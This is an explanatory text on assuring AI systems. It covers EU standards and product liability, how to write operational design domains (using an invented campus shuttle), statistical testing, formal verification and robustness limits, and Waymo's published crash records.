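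Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the quality management standard as finished and the trustworthiness and risk management standards as still in development. The committee has also finished a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, but companies cannot yet check their system's robustness against a European standard. The catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) marks even the quality management standard as not harmonised, so it carried no presumption of conformity when listed.

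To speed up their work, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft standard can skip the formal vote if it gets a positive response at the comment stage (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The committee will then deal with the comments in the next version. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary. It could get a robustness standard to companies sooner, but the first edition might contain faults that experts had already pointed out.

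Critics have also questioned who writes the standards. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, which investigates EU institutions, followed an exchange with the Commission about transparency in the standards bodies and the range of experts on the committee. A standard that sets out how to choose a tolerance will influence who bears the errors, so if engineers from large companies do most of the drafting, they will make some of the value judgements that the Act left open.

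Even a finished standard may not set the threshold a provider wants. The Serbian record describes high-level requirements that apply across sectors. These will probably help the classifier's provider choose a test and justify a threshold, but not establish whether 90% is enough on a motorway.

### When a product injures someone

Compensation has separate rules, which will change when the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, replaces a directive from 1985. The new directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to put it into national law. It makes clear that software, including AI, is a product, but exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

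An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and, for AI, the effect of any ability to keep learning after release.

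Suppose the classifier misses a stationary lorry in broad daylight and a driver is injured. A court must presume that a product is defective if the damage came from an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use. The manufacturer can try to rebut this presumption, but the driver does not have to explain what went wrong inside the model. If the crash happened in thick fog, the manufacturer could point to the 200-metre limit in its instructions. That might not be enough, since it is foreseeable that a motorway will have fog and that a road authority will leave the system on.

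The directive also makes test records more important. If the injured person has a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume a defect. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules that protect against the kind of harm that occurred. Once Article 15 applies, a proven breach of it could therefore help an injured person win compensation.

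Liability can continue after the sale. Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. Under the new rules, that defence fails if the defect came from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product was within the manufacturer's control. So a company that can update its classifier remotely, and knows that the classifier does not recognise a new type of lorry, has a strong reason to fix it.

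The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a recruitment system would have to rely on other laws, such as those on equality and data protection.

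## What is an operational design domain, and how is one written?

Engineers of automated vehicles write down the conditions they have designed a vehicle to handle, such as dry motorways in daylight, and call the result its operational design domain, or ODD. The EU's AI Act offers no comparable method for describing the circumstances that could affect how well a high-risk system works.

### Where the term comes from

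The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from J3016, a driving automation standard from the engineering association SAE International. The 2018 edition defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function" (quoted in *Operational design domain (ODD)*, a 2023 glossary entry from the British standards body BSI). These conditions can include weather, place, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

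J3016 is better known for its levels of automation. At level 3 the system drives but may ask a person to take over, and at level 4 it has to manage without that help. According to the ISO version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the levels depend on the roles of the human user, the driving system and the rest of the vehicle. A buyer therefore can't tell from the level where or when the vehicle can drive itself, except at level 5, which would have no such limits. ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, compares low-speed shuttles, which may follow set routes among pedestrians and cyclists, with a motorway system that works only on dry, divided, four-lane roads. Standardland's *ODD*, an online glossary entry, describes a vehicle that drives only within a fixed area, in daylight and at up to 25 mph.

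The British standards body published a much fuller list of conditions in August 2020, Khastgir's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), usually known as PAS 1883. It became a basis for ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023). The British document has since turned into a guide to the international one, as BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) explains. Both sort conditions into three families:

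- *Scenery* is whatever stays in place, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. A bridge that opens for boats counts as scenery because its location doesn't change.
- *Environmental conditions* are weather, dust and smoke, light, and any wireless connections the vehicle relies on.
- *Dynamic elements* are other road users and the vehicle itself, including its speed. Parked cars belong here.

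"Heavy rain" can mean different things to a salesperson and a tester, so Khastgir suggests numerical bands. Light rain is less than 2.5 millimetres an hour, moderate rain is up to 7.6 and heavy rain is up to 50. Daytime means more than 2,000 lux and night means less than 1 lux, with dim light in between.

Even a numerical limit in an ODD can be ambiguous. Rain varies over seconds and over tens of metres, so an ODD also has to state the period and area over which it is measured. If the limit is 5 mm/h averaged over ten minutes, nine minutes at 1 mm/h and one minute at 41 mm/h would meet it exactly, although the vehicle would have driven through a minute of heavy rain. Visibility limits have a different problem, because visibility describes what human eyes can see. A limit of 100 metres is therefore a poor guide to how well a radar will work.

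### Purpose, use, surroundings and design

People often confuse an ODD with a system's intended purpose, its concept of operations or its operational domain. Suppose a university wants a driverless shuttle.

| Term | What it describes | The campus shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | What the system is for | Carrying up to eight passengers between the station and the library |
| Concept of operations | How people will use it | A shuttle every 15 minutes from 7 am to 10 pm, with one remote operator for three shuttles |
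| Operational domain | The conditions the whole system will meet | The campus all year, including snow, dark evenings, delivery vans and open days |
| ODD | The conditions the design covers | A mapped route, with limits on rain, light, speed and crowds |

The AI Act gives the intended purpose a legal definition. The concept of operations is an older engineering idea, and the aviation agency EASA expects a detailed one from anyone seeking approval for an AI system. Applicants list the people who will use the system, divide the tasks between those people and the system, and describe scenarios from the users' point of view, including some in which the system performs badly. For the shuttle, one scenario might describe what the remote operator does when two shuttles stop at once.

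Keeping the four apart helps when something changes. If the university extends the service from 10 pm to midnight, the shuttle's purpose stays the same, but its concept of operations changes, and the shuttle will meet more darkness and probably more drunk students. The ODD can't be extended to cover these conditions until engineers show that the design can handle them, which may require improving it.

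The vocabulary varies. ISO calls the conditions in the place of use the *target operational domain*, and the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment the *current operational domain*. A European glossary entry, FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), treats both as synonyms of ODD. If a contract followed that glossary, the university could not tell whether the supplier had promised to cover every condition on campus or only those the vehicle was designed for. ISO describes the target domain as often larger than the ODD in one passage, but states in another that the ODD should generally be larger. Either can be larger. If the target domain is, as on this campus, the vehicle needs a safe response to the conditions its design doesn't cover.

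EASA uses *operational domain* for the conditions under which the whole system is designed to function, which is roughly what car makers mean by an ODD. It uses "ODD" only for the conditions under which the machine-learning part of the system is designed to function.

### From the whole system to the model

EASA separates the two because a description of the whole system is not detailed enough to guide the choice of training data. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, propose a way to get from one to the other. The researchers work at the German Aerospace Center. In their framework, developers:

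1. describe the concept of operations;
2. define the operational domain of the whole system;
3. break the system into functions and mark those that use machine learning;
4. derive an ODD for each machine learning component;
5. use that ODD to help choose the model's inputs and design.

Their worked example is PYCASX, research software that advises pilots on how to avoid a collision. Its operational domain covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and airspeeds up to 600 knots. One of its neural networks advises only on climbing or descending, so it needs the difference in altitude between the two aircraft as an input, not the altitude itself. The developers therefore replace altitude with this difference, and work out its range from the two aircraft's vertical speeds and the time until they would be closest.

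Suppose two aircraft can each climb or descend at 5,000 feet a minute and the network has to look 30 seconds ahead. Together they could close a vertical gap of 5,000 feet in that time. The training data would then need plenty of examples with altitude differences up to 5,000 feet, and there would be little point in collecting examples at 20,000.

The ODD for a machine learning component also records how the data are distributed within each range, because two datasets can cover the same range and still be very different, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check. Werner and colleagues also add a column for the sensor that supplies each measurement. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, had already contrasted this focus on data with the practice for cars, where engineers develop the ODD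 from driving scenarios.

A model's ODD can be wider than the system's. Developers might train the shuttle's pedestrian detector on rain of up to 15 mm/h but run the shuttle only in rain of up to 5 mm/h, because the extra data can make the model more stable near that lower limit.

### An ODD for the campus shuttle

The supplier might begin with the following limits, which are invented.

| Condition | Limit | How the shuttle or its staff check it |
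|---|---|---|
| Road type | A mapped 2 km route on campus paths closed to other motor traffic; no public roads | Map and satellite positioning |
| Surface | Asphalt or paving, dry or wet; no ice or snow | Staff inspection at 6.30 am |
| Rain | Up to 5 mm/h at the shuttle, averaged over one minute | Rain sensor |
| Light | At least 10 lux at the shuttle | Light sensor |
| Speed | Up to 15 km/h | Wheel sensors |
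| Pedestrians | Up to 20 people within 15 metres, including children, cyclists and wheelchair users | Cameras and laser scanner |

Most of these limits are easy to check. For example, a light meter can show whether a path at night is lit, and so inside the ODD, or unlit, and so outside it. Werner and colleagues are less careful in their own example, which excludes "adverse conditions" in the weather without defining them.

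Under the ISO standard, a broad category in the table includes everything below it. If the supplier had written only "rain", the shuttle would have to cope with a cloudburst. If it had written "the campus" instead of a mapped route, it would have included every car park and loading bay that it did not explicitly exclude. Werner and colleagues add that a table that includes two conditions also includes their combination. They assume that any condition missing from the table makes no difference to the system, and want developers to check that assumption.

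Khastgir reproduces the ODD of a shuttle that the Capri project trialled at London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The shuttle shared its space with pedestrians and animals, by day and night, in winds of up to 15 metres a second and rain of up to 10 mm/h. The ODD appears as both a checklist and a short text. The checklist allows snow and standing water in "small depths only", but doesn't define "small". The text allows both without mentioning depth, so an operator who relied on it could send the shuttle through a deep puddle.

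### Limits that nobody can measure

The campus shuttle's ban on ice is hard to apply because a thin layer of ice is hard to tell from wet paving, and an inspection at 6.30 am can't detect ice that forms at 8 pm. ISO requires developers to define conditions so that the vehicle can detect whether it is still within them. During trials, a safety operator or dispatcher can check this.

The supplier could replace the ban with a minimum surface temperature of 3°C, which a sensor can measure. The shuttle would then stay in its garage on many cold days when there was no ice. Alternatively, the university could heat or grit the path, so the shuttle would have less need to detect ice.

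A limit based on people's attention would be worse. If the supplier allowed only "attentive pedestrians", the shuttle could not reliably detect who was paying attention, and after a collision the supplier could always argue that the injured person had been distracted. Some students will look at their phones while walking, so the supplier has to design for them.

Other conditions belong in the ODD even though the model never receives a measurement of them. Werner and colleagues give the example of weather in a camera image. The training images need to include the right kinds of weather. If the shuttle also estimates the weather from its camera images, a dirty lens could impair both its pedestrian detection and its check on the conditions.

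### Conditions that are safe only separately

The shuttle's ODD allows rain and it allows dim light. To find out whether it should allow both together, engineers could compare the distance the shuttle needs to stop with the distance at which it detects a pedestrian. The stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ is the time before the brakes act and $a$ is the rate of braking. Suppose the brakes take half a second to act, and then slow the shuttle by 2.5 metres per second every second on a dry path and by 1.5 on a wet one. At 15 km/h, about 4.2 metres a second, the results might be as follows.

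| Conditions | Distance needed to stop | Distance at which it detects a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 5.6 m | 20 m |
| Rain, daylight | 7.9 m | 12 m |
| Dry, dim light | 5.6 m | 9 m |
| Rain, dim light | 7.9 m | 6 m |

The shuttle can stop in time in rain alone or dim light alone, but on a wet evening it would overshoot by almost two metres. Testing each condition separately would miss this. Khastgir warns developers to consider combinations of weather conditions, and notes that a checklist may not show when one limit depends on another.

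The supplier could add a rule limiting the shuttle to 10 km/h when it is raining and the light is below 2,000 lux. At that speed, the shuttle would need about 4 metres to stop. ISO gives a similar example of a vehicle that may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. EASA also expects ranges that depend on one another.

Nobody can write a rule for every combination of conditions, since even six conditions make 15 pairs and 20 groups of three. Engineers can reduce the work by looking for conditions that use up the same safety margin, as rain and darkness do here. They also have to consider how one condition changes another. When it rains, students hurry and put up umbrellas, which change their outline in the camera images. A test that sprayed water on the usual dummies would not include the hurrying or the umbrellas.

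### Conditions missing from the list

On a clear November afternoon, the shuttle drives towards a low sun and its cameras cannot pick out a cyclist. Every limit in the ODD is still satisfied, because the light is far above the 10 lux minimum, the path is dry, there are few people about, and the supplier forgot to set a limit for glare.

EASA calls this kind of case a *novelty*, meaning data that fall inside the ODD as written only because it omits a condition that would have excluded them. An *outlier* breaks at least one of the written limits, and is easier to catch because it can be checked against them.

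A standard list would have helped, because Khastgir's taxonomy includes the height and direction of the sun. It also includes fog, which is missing from the campus shuttle's ODD and the published Capri example. Under the rule that conditions missing from an ODD make no difference, both ODDs would imply that fog has no effect, which is hard to believe of any vehicle that relies on cameras.

ISO accepts that no practical ODD can cover every attribute or event in the place of use. The British taxonomy includes mirages and volcanic ash, but not graduation day, when hundreds of people in black gowns may be standing on the shuttle's route. Werner and colleagues recommend looking for missing conditions in the scenarios from the concept of operations, existing standards and data from similar systems, and asking experts. They caution against relying on existing data alone, because it may not fully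 represent the conditions of use. For example, a supplier that trained its shuttle on another university's summer recordings would probably not learn about low winter sun from those recordings.

### Clinics, trains and ships

According to Werner and colleagues, the maritime and railway industries have adapted the method from the car industry. *Autonomous systems on a leash*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, extends the definition of an ODD to any AI system. For example, the provider of an AI tool that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy might write these invented limits.

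| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Camera | Two named models, serviced within the past year |
| Clinic lighting | Below 20 lux while the nurse takes the photograph |
| Patients | Adults with diabetes, pupils at least 3.5 mm wide, no earlier surgery on the retina |
| Staff | Nurses who have completed the provider's training |

Such a list could have helped the Thai clinics described earlier, where a model could not grade many photographs because of poor lighting. With a lighting limit and a cheap light meter, a clinic could have discovered the problem before the first patient arrived. Staff could then have darkened the room or used another method.

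The families of conditions used for vehicles don't fit a clinic neatly, because patients don't belong under scenery or traffic. The mix of patients matters as much as the range. A tool for adults of any age might be used on almost nobody under 70 in one clinic and mostly on people in their forties in another, so the provider should record the mix it tested, as EASA expects for aircraft.

Excluding patients can also do more harm than stopping the shuttle in the rain, which leaves students to get wet. Pupils tend to get smaller with age, so the pupil limit would turn away many older people. A patient the tool can't examine might lose their sight if the clinic has no other way to check their eyes.

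### When an enemy chooses the conditions

The European Defence Agency's white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) contrasts civil aircraft with military systems. In civil aviation, regulations fix flight paths and procedures, and changes are rare and planned well in advance, so an ODD can stay the same for a long time. In war, an enemy may hide vehicles, use deception or change tactics to mislead the system. The white paper therefore expects military systems to adapt their ODDs.

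Engineers at the airbase that uses cameras to detect small drones can add snow to the ODD, collect images of drones in snow and test the system on them. But an enemy, unlike snow, can adapt to the system's weaknesses. If it learns that the cameras often miss drones flying just above the treetops, it will send them there. An average detection rate over ordinary flights would then be very misleading. The supplier could make the system easier to assure by excluding deliberate deception from the ODD, but the system would be of little use in a war.

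"Adapting the ODD" can mean rewriting the document or extending the range of conditions the design covers. The enemy can change the conditions around the system in an afternoon, but extending the design to cover them takes more engineering work, such as collecting data, retraining the model and testing it again. If a commander only rewrites the ODD to match the battlefield, the system will be no better at detecting drones. One research question EDA lists is when an autonomous system should be allowed to extend its own ODD without direct human intervention. Until there is a good answer, it seems safer to treat new enemy tactics as outside the ODD unless somebody has tested the system against them.

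The white paper also concludes that AI will require more assurance while a system is operating, because tests beforehand can cover less. But a separate passage plays down deception. It argues that tricks such as painting tanks pink will never stop, but that they were a remote concern in 2025, when land vehicles still struggled to drive themselves across natural terrain without GPS. This is a reasonable way to set research priorities, but it is less reassuring for a system already in service, because an enemy will look for whatever weakness the system has.

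Civilian and military systems differ only in degree. Fraudsters also change their behaviour once they learn what a bank's software looks for, so a fraud detector's ODD goes out of date in much the same way. Some military software, such as a tool that schedules repairs in a hangar, has a fairly stable domain.

### Narrowing the domain until the system passes

A sceptic might object that a provider can keep excluding difficult conditions until its system passes. ISO does leave the boundary of the ODD to the manufacturer's discretion. Under guidance from the University of York, developers may need to restrict the ODD further if they can't show that a vehicle is safe enough within it.

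Excluding conditions in which a system fails is often the right thing to do, as it was for the roadside classifier that failed in thick fog. But a provider can also fit the ODD to results it already has. Suppose the shuttle's supplier tests 40 combinations of rain, light and crowds, finds five failures and excludes those five. Some of the other 35 may have passed by luck, so the shuttle will look safer than it is until the supplier runs new tests inside the new boundary.

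A very narrow ODD can also leave a system of little use, even if the system can still run most of the time. Suppose the supplier lowers the shuttle's crowd limit from 20 people to 5, and this rules out only the ten minutes between lectures in each hour. The shuttle can still run 83% of the time, but if 60% of passengers travel between lectures, it now serves only the other 40%.

A careful buyer can prevent this by writing down its needs first. Khastgir gives the example of a city council that puts an ODD in its specification when it buys a transport service, and ISO wants developers to compare their ODD with stakeholders' requirements before deployment. If the university asks for 20 pedestrians and 5 mm/h of rain before it sees any test results, the supplier will have to admit that it can't meet the request. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that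 regulators ask applicants where the boundaries of the intended operational domain lie and what the system should not be used for.

Narrowing the ODD also creates work for the supplier, because the excluded conditions can still occur on the campus. The university controls the route and the timetable and could fence out pedestrians, but it can't control the rain. Each time the supplier lowers the rain limit, the shuttle will leave its ODD more often, and each time it leaves, it will have to detect this and respond safely. If the supplier excludes every difficult condition, the shuttle may spend most of the winter parked.

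The AI Act also limits how a supplier can narrow an ODD, through its rules on advertised uses and foreseeable misuse. But neither the Act nor the ODD standards set a minimum size, so a supplier can honestly offer a shuttle that runs only on dry summer mornings, and a university can buy it.

That choice is harder to defend when the limits exclude particular people. Suppose the shuttle's automatic ramp sometimes jams, and the supplier responds by allowing only passengers who can climb a step. The shuttle's test results would improve at once, but students who use wheelchairs could not ride it. The university has to decide whether to accept the service on those terms, and it should ask those students first.

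## How can reliable operation inside the domain be shown?

An ODD lists the conditions a system should handle. To show that the system does handle them, its provider has to test some of those conditions and reason from the results to the rest. According to Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, this takes three elements:

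- a description of the application domain that is precise enough for someone to draw random samples from it;
- minimum performance requirements that come from an assessment of the risks;
- a statistical test against those requirements, on independent samples drawn after training.

They call this testable quality *functional trustworthiness*. Doms worked for TÜV Austria, a certification company that sells a certificate for AI systems, so he had a commercial interest in the argument. But the statistics are standard, and the paper compares them with the ones used in randomised drug trials.

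### Drawing the sample

The campus shuttle's ODD allows rain of up to 5 mm/h but doesn't specify how often it rains, and a random sample depends on both. Nessler and colleagues accept that nobody can write down the probability of every situation a real system might meet, so they ask for a description, in words, of how someone could collect one sample at a time. The description should include technical details, such as camera resolution, and be clear enough for outside engineers who know the field to understand it in the same way.

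Suppose the test is whether the shuttle detects a pedestrian in its path early enough to stop. Staff could drive the route for a year with the shuttle's cameras running, list every occasion inside the ODD when someone was in the way, and draw from that list at random. If the supplier instead drew a trip at random and then one pedestrian from that trip, each person on a quiet trip would be more likely to be chosen than each person on a busy one, and the test would include too few crowded scenes.

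No information about the sample may reach the training process, even through what the engineers remember. This rules out a permanent official test set. Researchers reasonably use fixed sets to compare training methods, but engineers are more tempted to train for the test when a certificate depends on it. If they learn that the set includes a cyclist in a yellow raincoat, they will probably add yellow raincoats to the training data, and the shuttle may pass without getting any better at handling cyclists in green ones. The supplier therefore needs a fresh sample each time it retrains the model, including after a failed test.

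### How many trials are enough?

The minimum performance should follow from the risk. Suppose the shuttle finds someone in its path about 2,000 times a year, and the university accepts no more than one late detection in five years. The shuttle may then fail at most once in 10,000 encounters. Nessler and colleagues explain that in conventional engineering the likelihood of a failure is usually a fixed figure used in the risk assessment, whereas for a machine learning model it is a target that the assessment sets.

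A test can never show that the failure rate is zero, but it can put an upper limit on it. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of getting through $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After $n$ clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about $3/n$. A shuttle with a higher failure rate than this would get through the test without a failure less than 5% of the time.

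With 300 failure-free trials, the supplier can claim a failure rate below 1%. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 failure-free trials. If it plans a test that allows one failure, it needs about 47,000 trials, and if the test allows two, it needs about 63,000.

The supplier has to set the size of the test beforehand and report every attempt. Suppose the shuttle's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, which gives it a 5% chance of completing a test of 30,000 trials without a failure. A supplier that keeps running new tests and reports only the one without failures has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

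The trials also have to be independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 30,000 frames in less than 17 minutes, but they might show only a few dozen people. If the shuttle detects someone in one frame, it will probably detect them in the next, so the supplier has tested only a few dozen encounters, not 30,000.

At 2,000 encounters a year, one shuttle would need 15 years to collect 30,000. The supplier could use recordings from many similar campuses, but would then have to show that they belong to the same domain. Nessler and colleagues acknowledge that the effort may be very large, but say it is unavoidable for many applications.

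### The same shuttle on a wetter campus

Now take a less dangerous kind of failure, a trip that the shuttle cannot finish without help from the remote operator. Suppose this happens on 0.1% of trips in dry weather and 4% of trips in rain, all within the ODD. If $r$ is the share of trips that take place in rain, then

$$\text{overall failure rate} = (1-r)\times 0.1\% + r\times 4\%$$

| Share of trips in rain | Overall failure rate |
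|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 23% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 1.3% |

If the contract allows a failure rate of 1%, the shuttle, with the same software and ODD, passes easily on a campus where it rains 5% of the time and fails where it rains 30% of the time. The failure rate can also change on a single campus, for example if the supplier tests in a dry summer and the university starts the service in a wet autumn.

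The average also doesn't show how much reliability varies from day to day. With 60 trips a day, the operator would have to rescue the shuttle about once every 17 days in dry weather, but two or three times a day in constant rain.

The supplier should therefore report the two rates separately, so that each university can work out the overall rate for its own weather. A university that cares about wet days should also set a minimum for rain alone. A supplier that states only an average makes a claim about one mix of conditions, even if its ODD covers many others.

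### Rare conditions

Random samples contain few examples of rare conditions. If 1% of the 30,000 encounters with pedestrians happen in rain and dim light together, only 300 trials cover the combination where the shuttle had trouble stopping in time. If all 300 pass without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate in those conditions is 1%. The supplier could truthfully claim an overall failure rate below 1 in 10,000, although the shuttle might be failing in 1 in 100 encounters in rain and dim light.

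To deal with this, Nessler and colleagues suggest sampling critical conditions more often than they occur and adjusting the results. Suppose the supplier tests 10,000 trips, half in dry weather and half in rain, and needs to rescue the shuttle on 5 dry trips and 200 wet ones. The raw failure rate is about 2%, but no real campus has that mix of weather. Weighting the dry and wet rates by the actual weather gives about 0.3% for the campus where it rains 5% of the time. The supplier also gets a much better estimate for rain from 5,000 wet trips than from the 500 it would get by testing in that campus's usual weather.

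The number of trials needed rises quickly as conditions are added. Suppose the ODD has six conditions, and the supplier divides each into three bands, such as no rain, light rain and heavier rain. In a perfectly balanced test, 27,000 trials would put 3,000 in every combination of bands from any two conditions. If none failed, that would be enough to show a failure rate below 0.1% in each combination. Doing the same for every combination of bands from all six conditions would take almost 2.2 million trials.

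Targeted tests also cover only the conditions somebody thought of. A random sample from the real campus will sometimes include graduation day, or a low sun the supplier forgot to list, so it makes sense to combine targeted tests with random sampling.

### Simulation and altered images

Some situations are too dangerous to stage, such as a child running out from behind a delivery van. A supplier can instead simulate 10,000 versions of the scene overnight, with different speeds, distances and light. Simulation is good for finding failures and for checking that a new version of the software has not brought back old ones. An engineer still has to look at each failure, because some will come from flaws in the simulator.

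But 10,000 simulated runs without a failure do not show that the real failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, because the campus may differ from the simulator in ways that affect the cameras. Nessler and colleagues accept artificial samples as part of a test only if there are strong mathematical arguments for using them in that application. The supplier should at least simulate situations it has already tested for real and compare the results. If the operator has to rescue the shuttle on 4% of real wet trips but only 0.5% of simulated ones, the simulated rain is too easy.

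A *corruption test* alters real images by a set amount, for example by adding noise, blur or fog. The fog test on the roadside classifier was one example. Engineers can raise the severity step by step to find where performance starts to fall, which helps them choose a limit for the ODD. But the test can't give a failure rate in use, because the tester chooses the severity and the test doesn't account for how often such conditions occur.

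A developer may also train the model on altered images. Nessler and colleagues think developers should be free to do this, since the aim is a model that works. But if the tester uses the same alterations, the result may show only that the model has learned to handle those. An independent tester should therefore keep some kinds of alteration, such as water drops on the lens, secret.

### Proofs about small regions

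Random tests are a poor way to find weaknesses that an attacker might exploit. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) gives the well-known example of a small sticker on a stop sign that makes a model classify the sign as a speed limit sign. Inputs like this usually lie outside the distribution that a random test draws from, so a sample of 30,000 ordinary signs may contain none.

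*Formal verification* can rule out some of these attacks. Engineers try to prove mathematically that a model behaves as specified for every input in a defined region. For images, the region usually contains every image whose pixel values are within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of those in one photograph. A successful proof covers all of these images, including any that an attacker could construct, which no finite number of tests could do.

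The neighbourhood is very small, though. If the supplier has proofs for 1,000 photographs of pedestrians, it still has none for the next pedestrian the shuttle meets. It could choose the photographs at random and estimate how often a proof succeeds, but that estimate would again be statistical evidence. A change that looks small to people can also be large when measured in pixel values. If the sun goes behind a cloud, or the student takes one step to the left, thousands of pixels change, and the new image probably falls outside the region.

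A proof that the answer stays the same does not show that the answer is right. If the network labels a photograph of a student "empty path", the proof guarantees the same mistake throughout the neighbourhood. The proof covers only the network, so the shuttle could still fail because of a dirty lens or worn brakes. Verification can also need a lot of computing, which limits how many cases a supplier can check.

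The method is more useful when engineers can write down the correct behaviour as a formal rule. This is easier for the aircraft collision-avoidance software described earlier, whose inputs are a few numbers such as the difference in altitude. For example, engineers might try to prove that it never advises a pilot to climb when another aircraft is just above. No one has a comparable rule for which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian.

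### A theoretical limit on robustness

Even with unlimited computing power, nobody could prove that a useful classifier has the same safety margin around every image. Suppose that whenever the shuttle's network reports a pedestrian, it must also report one in every realistic image within distance $\varepsilon$. A long series of realistic images, each within $\varepsilon$ of the one before, could start with a student on the path and end with the path empty, for example as the student walks away into the dusk. If the network reports a pedestrian in the first image, it must then report one in every later image, including those where the path is empty.

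The network reports a pedestrian in the first image, so it must also report one in the second, which is within $\varepsilon$ of the first. The same reasoning applies to each later image in the series, until the network has to report a pedestrian on an empty path. A network meets the requirement only if it reports a pedestrian in every image or in none.

This argument needs the images to form an unbroken series. Hornischer also proves a more general result without that assumption, using four principles that seem reasonable:

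- If a model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour.
- Every trustworthy behaviour is robust.
- If a trustworthy behaviour does not occur on every input, there is some input on which the model robustly does not show it.
- If a behaviour is trustworthy, we can also trust that a small change will not trick the model into showing it when it otherwise would not.

However we define robustness and trustworthiness, all four principles can hold only if trustworthy behaviour is trivial. This means that if the model shows such a behaviour on one of the inputs similar to a given input, it shows it on all of them.

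We could give up the fixed margin and require only that every image has some margin, however small. Hornischer considers this too weak. Near the borderline the margin could shrink to less than a computer can represent, and an ordinary neural network would count as robust at recognising stop signs whatever its training. He finds a probabilistic definition more promising. It requires most of the images similar to a given image, for example more than 70%, to get the same answer as that image, with closer images counting more.

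The theorem means that a buyer should not demand the same margin on every image, since a supplier could meet that demand only by providing a useless classifier or making a false claim. It doesn't set a maximum accuracy, and a model can still have a fixed margin where the categories are well separated, with no realistic images between them.

The supplier can still guard against the most dangerous change of answer, from "pedestrian" to "empty path", by adding a third answer, "unsure", between them and making the shuttle slow down whenever the network gives it. If the range of inputs classed as "unsure" is wide enough, no small change to the input can take the network straight from one to the other. The shuttle will also slow down for some shadows.

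### A record from real streets

After release, a provider can collect more evidence than any test before release could produce. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, regularly publishes its crash rates beside those of human drivers. In September 2026, it released figures covering all 271.3 million miles its cars had travelled without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas up to the end of June.

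| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

These figures include crashes that were not Waymo's fault. They amount to 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

This is strong evidence, but only for the domain in which the cars drove. The human rates exclude freeways, and Waymo notes that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so the record can't show how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter. Waymo also changed its software over the several years the total covers, so the total is weaker evidence about the latest version. Waymo judges separately, before each release, whether its cars are safe enough, and treats the crash record as a later check.

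The changing mix of conditions also matters. Human crash rates vary across a city, so Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the areas where its own cars drive most. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because it has only annual averages for the miles people drive.

The $3/n$ rule also helps with reading the results for each city. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a company would need about 14 million miles without one to show that its cars do better. Waymo easily has enough miles overall, and had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in Atlanta, where it had no serious crashes, but it had driven only 8.6 million miles there, so its true rate could still be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. In Los Angeles it had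 none in 67.1 million miles, and the upper bound of about 0.04 is well below the human rate of 0.15.

Researchers outside the company have also found fewer crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police than human drivers did. Companies must report even minor contact, so the researchers read the crash reports to decide which ones to count. Only 22% of the 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles were serious enough that people would normally report them to the police.

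The results varied between cities. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% above. Waymo's own figures show a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but they are for crashes with injuries and cover a different period, so both results can be right.

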